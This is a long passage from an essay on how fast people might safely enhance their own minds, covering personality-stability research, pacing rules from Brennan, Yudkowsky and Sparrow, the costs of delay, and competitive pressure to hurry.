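It isn't clear what "10 per cent smarter" would mean. An IQ score ranks a person against others of about the same age. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points. Someone who scores 110 is ahead of about three-quarters of people, but she isn't 10 per cent more intelligent than average, just as a day at 11°C isn't 10 per cent hotter than a day at 10°C. Ten successive increases of 10 per cent would raise a score of 100 to 259, which has no clear meaning because nobody is near that level to be ranked against.

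Speed has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that someone does arithmetic 10 per cent faster. But the same improvement can look enormous or modest depending on what we measure. Suppose each extra piece in a puzzle doubles the number of arrangements a person has to check. If she becomes 1,024 times faster, she can solve puzzles with ten more pieces in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If she could solve 40-piece puzzles before, she can now solve 50-piece ones, so a roughly thousandfold gain in speed increases the size of puzzle she can solve by 25 per cent.

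Most upgrades would also affect several abilities at once. One might double the number of digits she can hold in her head, speed up her arithmetic by 10 per cent, and leave her judgement of other people unchanged. If the three abilities count equally, she has improved by 37 per cent. If judgement of people counts for nine-tenths of the total and the others for a twentieth each, she has improved by 5.5 per cent. Whether the step counts as small therefore depends on how the abilities are weighted, and someone has to choose the weights.

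The essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* observes that in practice "intelligence" means whatever people can measure reasonably easily, and that raising only those traits could be distorting. A speed limit on self-enhancement has the same weakness. If it covers memory and arithmetic but nobody knows how to measure tact, a person's tact could change at any speed without breaking the limit.

A gain in ability is also different from a change in who someone is. A perfect memory for telephone numbers would be an immense gain in one ability but might change little else about her, while a slight loss of patience could end her marriage. To protect her identity, she needs to know how many links with her earlier self survive a step, and to protect her values, she needs to know what she will stop caring about. She can't infer either from how much cleverer she becomes.

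### How much do people change anyway?

One possible standard is how fast people change in ordinary life, which psychologists have studied by testing the same people decades apart. They often report rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on a trait at two times. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to the others, and 0 would mean that their earlier places did not predict their later ones.

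*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) covered the longest period, 63 years. Teachers had rated 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. At about 77, 174 of them rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. For none of the six characteristics did these later ratings have a significant positive correlation with the teachers' ratings. A model that allowed for differences between kinds of rater gave correlations of .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance.

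Another long-term study, *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019), found more stability. It compared the answers 1,795 Americans gave about themselves in adolescence and 50 years later. The average correlation was .23, or .31 after correction for measurement error. The table also includes two earlier studies that Harris and colleagues review.

| People tested again | Interval | Who rated them | Correlations |
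|---|---|---|---|
| 99 men, first tested in middle age | 30 years | Themselves both times | .28 to .74 |
| 799 people from Hawaii, first rated at 6 to 12 | About 40 years | Teachers, then themselves | .00 to .29 |
| 1,795 Americans, first tested in adolescence | 50 years | Themselves both times | .31 on average, corrected |
| 174 Scots, first rated at about 14 | 63 years | Teachers, then themselves and someone close | .12 at most |

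Damian and colleagues suspect that the Scottish correlations were so low because different people did the rating and each characteristic was measured with a single question. This is plausible, since even at 77, when participants and their friends or relatives rated the same person at the same time, their ratings correlated at only .26 to .48. The Scottish sample was also so small that the true value of its highest correlation, .12, could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to .27. The American study is therefore the better guide to how much of a personality lasts.

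Even a correlation of .31 is low. If scores follow a bell curve, the more sociable of two of the Americans at 16 has about a 60 per cent chance of still being the more sociable at 66, compared with 50 per cent if scores at the two ages were unrelated. The average level of each trait also moved by about half a standard deviation, generally towards greater maturity. Depending on the trait, between 20 and 60 per cent of people changed by more than measurement error would explain.

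The researchers also compared each person's whole pattern of traits, such as being more anxious than organised, across the 50 years. These patterns correlated at .37, but part of that resemblance comes from features most people share. The correlation for what was distinctive about each person was only .17.

Much of the change happens early. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 152 studies and estimated correlations between trait measurements taken just under seven years apart. The correlations rose from .31 in childhood to .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30, and about .74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a later meta-analysis of newer data from 178,503 people, also found that stability rises through early life, but with little further increase after 25.

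### Are we already weakly connected to our younger selves?

If personality makes up much of what connects a person to her past, life without enhancement may already weaken that connection greatly, yet few people think of growing old as a series of deaths. A woman of 66 may resemble herself at 16 only a little more than she resembles one of her old classmates, at least in the traits that made each of them distinctive.

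However, the correlations don't count Parfit's links. A whole class could become much kinder and more patient while everyone kept the same rank, and the correlation would still be 1. Personality questionnaires also leave out many of the links that matter most to people, such as memories of a wedding, a friendship begun at school, or a promise still in force. The figures show that temperament links the stages of a life more weakly than people might suppose, but they don't measure how strong the other links are.

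Some traits are much more stable. In the same Scottish group, Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, found that scores on an intelligence test at age 11 correlated at .72 with scores on a reading test at 77. A person's intellectual ability relative to her peers, the trait that enhancement is meant to change, therefore seems to be among her more durable ones.

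Enhancement would usually add to ordinary change, so the fact that people accept so much change over fifty years doesn't by itself show that they should be able to accept the same amount again from enhancement. *Personality over time* (2021), a historical review, estimates from early studies that personality measures correlate at .96 after one year, which implies .65 after ten if the rate is constant. If upgrades added change at the same rate, the ten-year correlation would fall to about .42, and a person would change as much in 25 years as she otherwise would in 50.

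Ordinary drift also seems to slow down. If the yearly rate in the review stayed constant for 50 years, the correlation would fall to about .12, well below the figure that Damian and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the samples and tests differ, but those researchers also cite a model in which correlations level off at around .20, partly because influences such as a person's genes stay the same. Change from a series of upgrades might not slow down in this way, particularly if the upgrades altered whatever keeps drawing her back towards her old self.

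### Matching the ordinary pace

Someone could decide to change no faster than people do without enhancement. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) provides a figure that could set this limit, based on eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. From ages 15 to 90, the average level of the five main personality traits shifted by about 0.02 standard deviations a year.

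If she applied that limit to her intelligence, she could gain 0.3 IQ points a year and would need a century to gain 30. But individuals can change faster than the average, because one person's rise cancels another's fall. Some groups also change much faster. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that medical students' average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations between the ages of 21 and 26. At that rate, she could gain 30 points in 14 years. If she took a growing child as her model, as Bostrom's letter does, she could go faster still.

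Even if everyone agreed on the speed, a person who kept to it might still change an unusual amount. Conscientiousness rises and falls over a lifetime. Wright and colleagues estimate that its average level moves a total of 1.91 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90, but ends up only 0.48 above where it began. An enhanced trait would presumably keep moving in one direction, so at the ordinary speed it could end up about four times as far from its starting point.

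Outsiders can set a limit of this kind, so a later self can't relax it just because she has stopped caring. But the limit could rise if researchers kept updating it, because once enhancement became common, people's ordinary rate of change would include the effects of their upgrades. If each generation allowed itself to change 10 per cent faster than the last, the limit would be more than ten times higher after 25 generations.

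An ordinary pace of change is not necessarily harmless either. The politicians in Davies's example lost their love for each other over years of ordinary change. The rule is most persuasive as a protection for identity, because nearly everyone believes that people remain the same people through the changes of ordinary life.

### One step per generation

Brennan's scheme gives society far longer to look for problems than any of the other rules. It also gives each generation a vote, which makes it the most public of the five.

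Brennan thinks a step can go ahead without everyone's agreement. Some communities might refuse all enhancement, as the Amish avoid much modern technology, and fall further behind with each step. He accepts this, pointing out that nobody held a global vote on the internet or mobile phones. But a community that had refused ten rounds of enhancement would be living among people several times as capable, who might not regard its members as equals. The slow pace would have protected only the people who took the steps.

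A step that is moderate for most people could be drastic for a few. Brennan compares such cases to unusual reactions to a medicine, and would count an enhancement as too strong only if it had radical effects on too many people. In a population of eight billion, if one person in a hundred reacted badly, 80 million people would be affected. A thirty-year pause might stop the next generation from repeating the mistake, but it would come too late to protect those already affected.

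A generation isn't a fixed length of time. If people lived for a thousand years and had children at 300, a tenfold gain at 10 per cent per generation would take 7,500 years. If uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, a generation might last an afternoon. Brennan's ban on uploading avoids the second problem, but longer lives would still extend his timetable.

### Waiting for a new mind to settle

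A person following Yudkowsky's two limits would upgrade again after she had made her new abilities her own, but before her accumulated experience outgrew her ability to make sense of it. These limits fit the reasons for going slowly better than a fixed number of years does, because some people need more time than others and some upgrades are harder to absorb.

It is hard to tell when she has finished adjusting to an upgrade. Feeling used to it isn't enough. A summary of Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* points out that a new sports car seems less wonderful after a month, and its owner may have learned nothing from it. Better evidence would be that she uses the new ability without thinking about it, has applied it to projects she already cared about, and can explain its results to an old friend. But she may never finish adjusting to some abilities. A musician can spend her life finding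 new uses for a good ear, so if she had to finish before her next upgrade, she would never get it.

The rule could also fail by letting her go ever faster. Suppose she needs five years to absorb her first upgrade, and each upgrade makes her 10 per cent faster at absorbing the next. Her first 25 waits would take about 50 years in total. All the waits after that, however many upgrades she had, would add up to only five more years, because

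5 + 5/1.1 + 5/1.1² + … = 55

Real brains and computers would reach physical limits long before anyone had infinitely many upgrades. A larger mind might also have more to integrate, which would keep the waits from shrinking. But nothing in the rule itself keeps them from shrinking, so someone who followed it honestly could find her gradual enhancement becoming rapid.

### Tests and locks

Instead, she could have to pass a test before each step. The test might cover her health, her values, her understanding of the next upgrade, or all three. Her pace would then depend on her results. She could move on within days if she did well, but might have to wait indefinitely if her last upgrade had gone wrong.

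*31 Laws of Fun* suggests that people who have grown strong enough to build something dangerous by themselves will, with luck, also know what it does and be wise enough not to misuse it. No one else would have to judge whether they were ready, but options would have to be harder to unlock the more dangerous they were. Under such a rule, a person might be free to use any upgrade she could design and build herself, which would keep her from taking a step she didn't understand. The rule wouldn't have helped Gandhi, who could have become a brilliant chemist, made the pills in his own laboratory, and still cared a little less about murder after each one.

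Examiners also make errors, and these accumulate. Suppose one upgrade in twenty is harmful and examiners catch nine out of ten harmful ones. The chance that a given upgrade is harmful and gets past them is only 1 in 200, but the chance that at least one harmful upgrade gets past them is 12 per cent over 25 upgrades and 39 per cent over 100. Stricter examiners would miss fewer harmful upgrades but reject more sound ones. If they wrongly failed 5 per cent of sound upgrades, someone whose 25 upgrades were all sound would have a 72 per cent chance of failing at least once.

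The examiners' job gets harder as she advances. Unenhanced examiners may not be able to tell a bad answer from one they can't follow, and examiners as enhanced as she is may share her faults. The examiners would do best at judging things that people can recognise without being as intelligent as she is, such as whether she keeps her promises or still listens to her sister.

### Letting her decide

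A woman's own choice matters under every rule, since nobody should have to accept an upgrade she doesn't want. If her choice were the only rule, she could set a pace that fits her circumstances. She might want to stay as she is until her children have grown up, then take three upgrades in quick succession. She could also refuse any upgrade that threatened her values, but this protects them only while she still holds them.

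People may also be poor judges of what is likely to change. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated personality as more stable than self-esteem or satisfaction with life, but survey data showed that it changed about as much, and sometimes more. Because the question was about people in general, the study doesn't directly show how well people predict their own futures. But someone who thinks her temperament is fixed may not ask how an upgrade will affect it.

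Permanent access to upgrades adds the risk that people will eventually give in to a reckless one. *31 Laws of Fun* warns against surrounding people with dangerous temptations, because they would have to resist every time. If a woman could have a reckless upgrade on any day, and had a one in ten thousand chance of giving in each day, she would have a 31 per cent chance of doing so within ten years and a 97 per cent chance within a century. A compulsory one-month delay between requesting an upgrade and receiving it would remove most of this risk and leave the decision with her.

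### Whose clock?

Rules stated in years stop making sense for a mind that runs much faster than a brain. At a thousand times human speed, an upload lives through a year in under nine hours. If each year she lives through brings a 10 per cent upgrade, she becomes ten times as capable in about nine calendar days. Her husband, who still has an ordinary brain, would hardly have time to notice the first upgrade before the second.

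Counting calendar years causes the opposite problem. If the same upload may improve by only 2 per cent per calendar year, she experiences a thousand years between improvements and 35,000 years before her capacity doubles. Someone who believes that minds need to grow to make sense of their memories would find that far too slow.

Lived time seems the right measure for integration and for psychological links, because a person forms memories and intentions only while she is experiencing something. But her husband, her sister and her doctor also need months of their own lives to get to know her new self. A conversation that takes her husband an hour lasts nearly six weeks for her. She could solve this by running at human speed whenever she was with them. A rule might then require two years of such shared time after each upgrade and let her live the rest at any speed.

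A third possibility is to count events. In the same ten years, one person might raise a child, change careers and lose a parent, while another carves table legs. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky says that a mind that changes as little as Peer's is "scarcely experiencing time". Damian and colleagues cite a review of studies linking particular events to changes in personality. For example, starting a first romantic relationship was associated with higher extraversion and lower neuroticism, though such effects may be modest and the evidence is preliminary.

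Events also reveal faults that the passage of time alone would not, so they are a useful addition to lived and shared time. If an upgrade has damaged how a woman grieves, she may not find out until someone she loves dies. But events are a poor replacement for either kind of time. A death can't reasonably be planned as a test, and a simulated one might not test the same thing. Counting events would also tempt an impatient person to rush through a marriage or a career to qualify for the next step.

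### Why one speed won't do

The four protections that slowness is said to offer require very different intervals between upgrades. The table applies the assumptions from earlier sections to a woman who has just had one upgrade and wants another.

| Protection | Assumption | How soon she could take another step |
|---|---|---|
| Staying the same person | Each step keeps 99 per cent of her links, and half must survive each day | After 21 minutes of lived time |
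| Keeping what she cares about | Each step weakens a value slightly, and she can accept only five such steps | At any time up to the fifth step, and never after it |
| Experiences worth having | She needs two years to recover from each step before she can enjoy it | After about two and a half years |
| Catching mistakes | A fault takes five years to show | After more than five years |

The numbers are illustrative, but the differences between the rows don't depend on them. Parfit's test for continuity allows dozens of steps a day. For both connectedness and her values, though, the total change matters more than the wait between steps. To catch mistakes, the right interval depends on how long faults stay hidden, which she may not know in advance.

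Using the longest interval is cautious, but it has its own drawbacks. In the earlier model of settling into new minds, she lost nearly half of her good life by waiting five years between upgrades instead of two and a half. Waiting can also let a fault become permanent, so she might do better to look for faults sooner, with more tests, than to wait longer.

Setting different speeds for different changes might be more sensible. She could improve her eyesight quickly, since a mistake would be obvious and wouldn't affect her values, but alter her emotions much more slowly. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends trying to change one's surroundings before altering anyone's mind, and a quieter office might help her concentration as much as an implant. Separate speeds would be harder to maintain inside the brain, however. If Yudkowsky is right that each part works properly only when the others are in the state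 it is adapted to, she couldn't enlarge one part quickly while the rest changed slowly. Everything connected to the part that needed the most caution would have to change as slowly as that part did.

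## What does going slowly cost, and could it last if others hurry?

If a woman enhances every part of her mind only as fast as the part that needs the most caution, she could take centuries to become posthuman, and she might die first. Medicine that stopped ageing would reduce this risk but not remove it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that people who kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds would live for about 1,400 years on average. At that rate, roughly a quarter would die within 400 years, and nearly four in ten within the 695 years it takes to achieve a thousandfold gain at 1 per cent a year. Those who survived would have spent most of that time with lesser minds than they could have had.

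Going slowly could also lead to the deaths of people who never wanted to be enhanced. Bostrom puts the number of deaths worldwide at about 170,000 a day. If cleverer people would find cures for ageing and disease, and a thirty-year pause between upgrades delayed those cures by the same amount, about 1.9 billion people would die in the meantime. That is an upper limit on the deaths caused by the delay, since cures wouldn't prevent every death and unenhanced scientists might find some of the cures anyway.

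Bostrom compares deciding when to build superintelligent AI to a heart patient deciding when to have risky surgery. If she waits, a better surgeon may come along, or she may die. The same reasoning applies to self-enhancement. Suppose a woman has a 1 per cent chance of dying in any year. An operation that would greatly lengthen her life now kills 20 per cent of patients, and surgeons reduce that risk by a tenth every year. If she has the operation today, she has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If she waits eight years, her chance is 84 per cent, even allowing for the risk that she dies before then. If she waits fifty years, the operation is almost perfectly safe, but her overall chance falls to 60 per cent because she may die before having it.

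Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the upgrade safer by enough to outweigh the risk of dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's models, the longest waits make sense when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting brings little benefit.

These calculations count only people who are already alive. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, counts everyone who might ever live. He concludes that delaying advanced technology loses an enormous amount of value, but that standard utilitarians should still care more about safety than speed, because a disaster could prevent all of those future lives. On that view, even a slightly better chance of avoiding ruin would justify a few centuries of gradual enhancement, though this may not persuade a 70-year-old who wants to live.

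In Brennan's scheme, the first generation takes the risk of trying untested enhancements but, as he admits, probably won't live to see radical ones. He also says there is no guarantee that later generations will see them, since one of them could decide to stop. The people most eager for enhancement therefore have the least reason to follow his timetable.

### The enhanced rat race

People who did enhance themselves gradually might find that less patient people had overtaken them. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, describes a society in which everyone is overtaken, however eager they were to enhance themselves.

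He assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so they seem clumsy after five years and are badly out of date after ten. He also assumes that people can't update many of them. Parents can select an embryo's genes only once. A brain implant might work only if a young child's brain learns to use it, as with the cochlear implants that let some deaf children hear. Surgery on an adult can leave scar tissue that rules out a better device later.

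Suppose a woman gets the best enhancements available when she is 20. For two or three years, she is ahead of nearly everyone. Then younger people arrive with better ones, and she will never again be as well suited as they are to the most responsible jobs. Today, people's best years relative to others last perhaps two or three decades. Sparrow expects that people with only two or three such years would work furiously during them to prepare for a long decline. Afterwards they would regret not having waited for a better model and envy those who had one. Living longer would make this worse by adding years of being obsolete.

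An old enhancement could even be worse than none. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer went out of business and the implant stopped working, that person would be worse off than someone who had never had one.

This can happen even if nobody enhances themselves to get ahead. A woman who wanted a better memory only for the pleasure of remembering things would still have to compete for work with people whose memories were better than hers. Sparrow concludes that it would be rational to accept such enhancements if they were available, but that it could also be rational to prefer that nobody had them. He suggests that societies might ban the ones people can't update.

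How far she falls behind depends heavily on the speed of progress. If the best enhancements improved by 10 per cent a year, people enhanced twenty years after her would be 6.7 times as capable. If they improved by 20 per cent a generation, as in the earlier illustration of Brennan's scheme, the next generation would be only 20 per cent more capable. Sparrow accepts that people might put up with obsolescence at a "genteel pace", after enjoying their enhancements for three or four decades, because each generation already gives way to the next. His argument therefore supports slower progress for everyone, at least as an alternative to a ban.

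It doesn't support one person's decision to go slowly while others don't. A woman who can upgrade isn't stuck with an old enhancement, but if she waits five years between upgrades and her colleagues wait one, she will be at the same disadvantage by choice. Being able to upgrade also creates pressure to do it. Sparrow points out that people replace working computers because everyone else's have changed. Employers might similarly come to expect the latest memory enhancement.

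### Two people and two speeds

Suppose two colleagues can each enhance themselves slowly or quickly. If both go slowly, life is worth 5 to each. Hurrying subtracts 2 for a person, because she gives up the protections of going slowly. Being ahead of the other adds 3, and being behind subtracts 3. The table shows what life is worth to the first colleague in each case. The second faces the same choice.

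| | The other goes slowly | The other hurries |
|---|---|---|
| She goes slowly | 5 | 2 |
| She hurries | 6 | 3 |

Whatever her colleague does, she gains 1 by hurrying. The same is true for her colleague, so both hurry and each gets 3, when each could have had 5 if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better information wouldn't solve it, because both already understand the situation perfectly.

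The result changes if she doesn't care much about winning, so that getting ahead adds only 1 to her payoff while falling behind still subtracts 3. Hurrying alone now gives her 4, less than the 5 she gets if both go slowly. Her best choice is to do whatever her colleague does, so she should go slowly if she thinks her colleague is more likely than not to do the same. Two sincere gradualists might be in this position, and a promise they both believed could be enough to keep them going slowly.

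Promises to go slowly are harder to rely on in a large group. If each of a hundred people has a 1 per cent chance of hurrying, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. That may not matter if the impatient person gets one good job and leaves the rest, but it would matter a great deal if she became capable enough to do everyone's job.

### People who refuse, and people who catch up

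Brennan expects that some people won't want enhancement at any speed. He thinks society can go ahead without them, but worries that they could end up in danger as well as in an inferior position. He takes this worry from Agar, who distinguishes three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have the most. Much cleverer beings might claim a fourth, higher level. Brennan mentions a hypothetical case from the philosopher Thomas Douglas in which doctors experiment on ordinary people without their consent to help these higher beings.

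Philosophers disagree about whether a fourth level is possible, and Allen Buchanan thinks it isn't. But even if he is right, people who refused enhancement would be in danger if the most powerful members of society thought he was wrong. Agar bases his fear on how humans treat animals.

Small steps don't help people who refuse them, so Brennan would let an unenhanced person take a radical step to catch up, though he would never let society as a whole take one. He thinks fairness requires this exception, and that most of the usual objections don't apply to her because she would gain moral status and be able to enjoy the science and sport of the people around her. Only the risk to her identity would remain, and he thinks she could rightly choose to "psychologically euthanise" herself.

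The comparison with euthanasia exposes a difficulty in his reasoning. A woman who enhances herself because she has fallen behind may not survive as the same person. If she doesn't, the higher status and new pleasures go to someone else and can't compensate her for the loss. A dying patient who asks for euthanasia at least wants to escape something that nobody else caused. The woman may be trying to escape how her neighbours treat people like her, and they could change that without replacing her.

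The exception could also weaken the rule. People with ordinary lifespans could not take much advantage of it, because they would die long before society had gone far enough ahead. But someone who lived for centuries could sit out ten rounds of 20 per cent and then ask for the whole sixfold gain in one operation. She would be doing what the rule forbids, although other people would already have tested the result. If many people planned to do this, few would be left to take the early steps.

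The rule would still prevent society as a whole from jumping into the unknown. But if it is meant to protect each person from losing herself, the exception removes that protection from the people who need it most.

A gradualist could offer them a slower way to catch up. A woman ten steps behind who took one step every five years, while society took one every thirty, would draw level in sixty years. Brennan might count even this as radical, because he measures enhancements against a person's own baseline, but she could at least stop halfway. Her children wouldn't need the exception, because under his conditions they could receive the earlier enhancements, if their parents agreed, before they were old enough to have much to lose.

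### The case for hurrying

Some people think enhancement should come much sooner for everyone's sake. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, argues in the essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) that humanity needs smarter people because of the danger from AI. Benson-Tilsen expects AI that could outthink humans to kill everyone unless someone first works out how to make it safe, and doubts that people alive today can work that out.

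The argument begins with a test that Bostrom and Ord devised. The danger presumably wouldn't be smaller if people were less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were exactly the best level for avoiding disaster. So more intelligence would probably help. Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't a proof, and that part of the reason for believing the conclusion is that Yudkowsky believes it.

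A stronger argument against going slowly is that people get only one chance to solve some problems. Most inventors can build something that fails, find out why, and try again. If the first failure would kill everyone, people have to rely on foresight, which takes intelligence. Gradualists hope to learn from small mistakes, which they couldn't do with such problems. They might be right that slow change is safer for each person's mind, but it could still leave humanity too slow to deal with other dangers.

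However, the haste Benson-Tilsen wants doesn't require anyone to change quickly. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* favours creating babies from cells with genes that promote high intelligence. Even on optimistic assumptions, editing the genes in adults' brains would raise their ability by two or three standard deviations at most. The aim is to produce many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Benson-Tilsen stops there because changing how humans develop has many dangers, and going further would add to them needlessly.

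A woman who takes four centuries to enhance herself could support this plan without hurrying. The plan conflicts more with Brennan's scheme, which would spread such a gain over many generations.

Benson-Tilsen takes value drift seriously, but uses the term to cover more than a change in one person's values. The worry is that people might create minds with distorted or alien values. The risk is highest for simulated brains, because researchers would fill gaps in the copy by trial and error. It is lower for the other methods, which modify a normal human brain, and a genetically enhanced child would also have a human childhood. But a child designed before birth has no earlier values, so endorsement by an earlier self could not protect her.

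*HIA and X-risk part 2*, also by Benson-Tilsen, gives reasons why the plan might backfire. Society might be bad at passing on its values to people so unlike anyone it had raised before. Higher intelligence might not bring wisdom. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control. Governments might also rush to build AI because a rival was enhancing its people, and rapid change might overwhelm the institutions that keep dangerous technology in check. Benson-Tilsen still favours speed despite these risks.

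A child born in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047, and one reader of the essay thought it quite likely that AI would surpass humans before enhanced children could help. Benson-Tilsen replies that there is a substantial chance AI will take much longer. *New cause area* (2026) makes a more modest proposal. It gives top priority to slowing AI down, and suggests that having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce the risk of extinction by about a percentage point. If that rough guess is right, a ten-year delay would mean 80 million more deaths on average, out of eight billion people. But this plan to speed up enhancement still depends on AI developers going slowly.

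### Who could keep the fast from overtaking the slow?

One of Yudkowsky's rules in *31 Laws of Fun* is to keep vastly superior minds away from everyone else, and he explains why in *Amputation of Destiny* using two works of fiction. In C. S. Lewis's first Narnia book, four children fight a witch, but the lion Aslan could have beaten her without them. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, artificial Minds run everything, and humans do nothing useful that a Mind couldn't do better. Yudkowsky would prefer people to grow more intelligent at a rate that is good for them, without competing with such minds, and to decide later what other minds to create. The alternative is to change people's emotions so that being unnecessary doesn't bother them.

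A reader pointed out that the superior minds might be other people. Among six billion humans, someone will always want to improve "really really fast", and it seems odd to forbid a person to become intelligent because her neighbours aren't ready. Yudkowsky, who had already considered this, replied that if others can grow as fast as they like, you may have to grow faster than you want just to keep up. He suggested that a single authority, if powerful enough, could fence off people who grow too fast or slow down their experience of time.

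The second solution would be practical only for uploads or something like them. Suppose most people improve by 1 per cent in each year they experience, and one woman improves by 10 per cent. If the authority ran her mind at about a tenth of normal speed, she would improve by 1 per cent per calendar year, like everyone else. She would still improve by 10 per cent for each year she experienced, but she would experience only about 38 days per calendar year.

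Another reader objected that this would divide society, since people running at different speeds can't easily spend time together. Fences would also divide people. If a wife grew quickly, she would end up on the other side of a fence from her husband, which would protect him from competing with her by separating them. If he followed her to save the marriage, he would be growing faster than he wanted, which the fence was supposed to prevent.

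Any such authority would also have to control people who kept getting cleverer, so it would have to be at least as capable as they were. It could then look a lot like Aslan. Yudkowsky's answer is a superintelligent machine that isn't conscious and isn't a character in anyone's story. *31 Laws of Fun* adds that choosing good general rules at the start would be better than continually interfering in individual lives. That would make the authority less intrusive, but people would have to get the rules right before they were wise enough to know what the rules should be.

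Sparrow relies on more ordinary authorities. Governments can refuse to pay for research or prohibit it, and they already license the surgeons and pharmacists who would supply many enhancements. He argues that societies have often declined to develop things they could have built, so technology can be stopped, and that nobody wants to legalise murder just because the law fails to prevent some murders. His methods would work best for brain surgery and be much less effective against an upload who could edit her own software, or against people who went abroad. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* had already suggested Singapore and Costa Rica as places that might take a hands-off approach to research.

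Governments could instead make it matter less who is ahead. In the example of the two colleagues, suppose taxes and public services reduced the gain from being ahead and the loss from being behind to 1 each. Going slowly would then be worth 5 to each colleague if the other also went slowly and 4 if the other hurried. Hurrying would be worth 4 and 3 in the same two cases. Each would do better to go slowly whatever the other did, so nobody would have to police their upgrades.

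Sparrow considers that enhanced people could create enough wealth to support everyone else, and that others could benefit from living among them, but he doubts that this would be enough. He thinks that once people's basic needs are met, they care at least as much about their position relative to others as about how much they have. A woman with a generous income might still hurry to enhance herself if nobody wanted her opinion any more.
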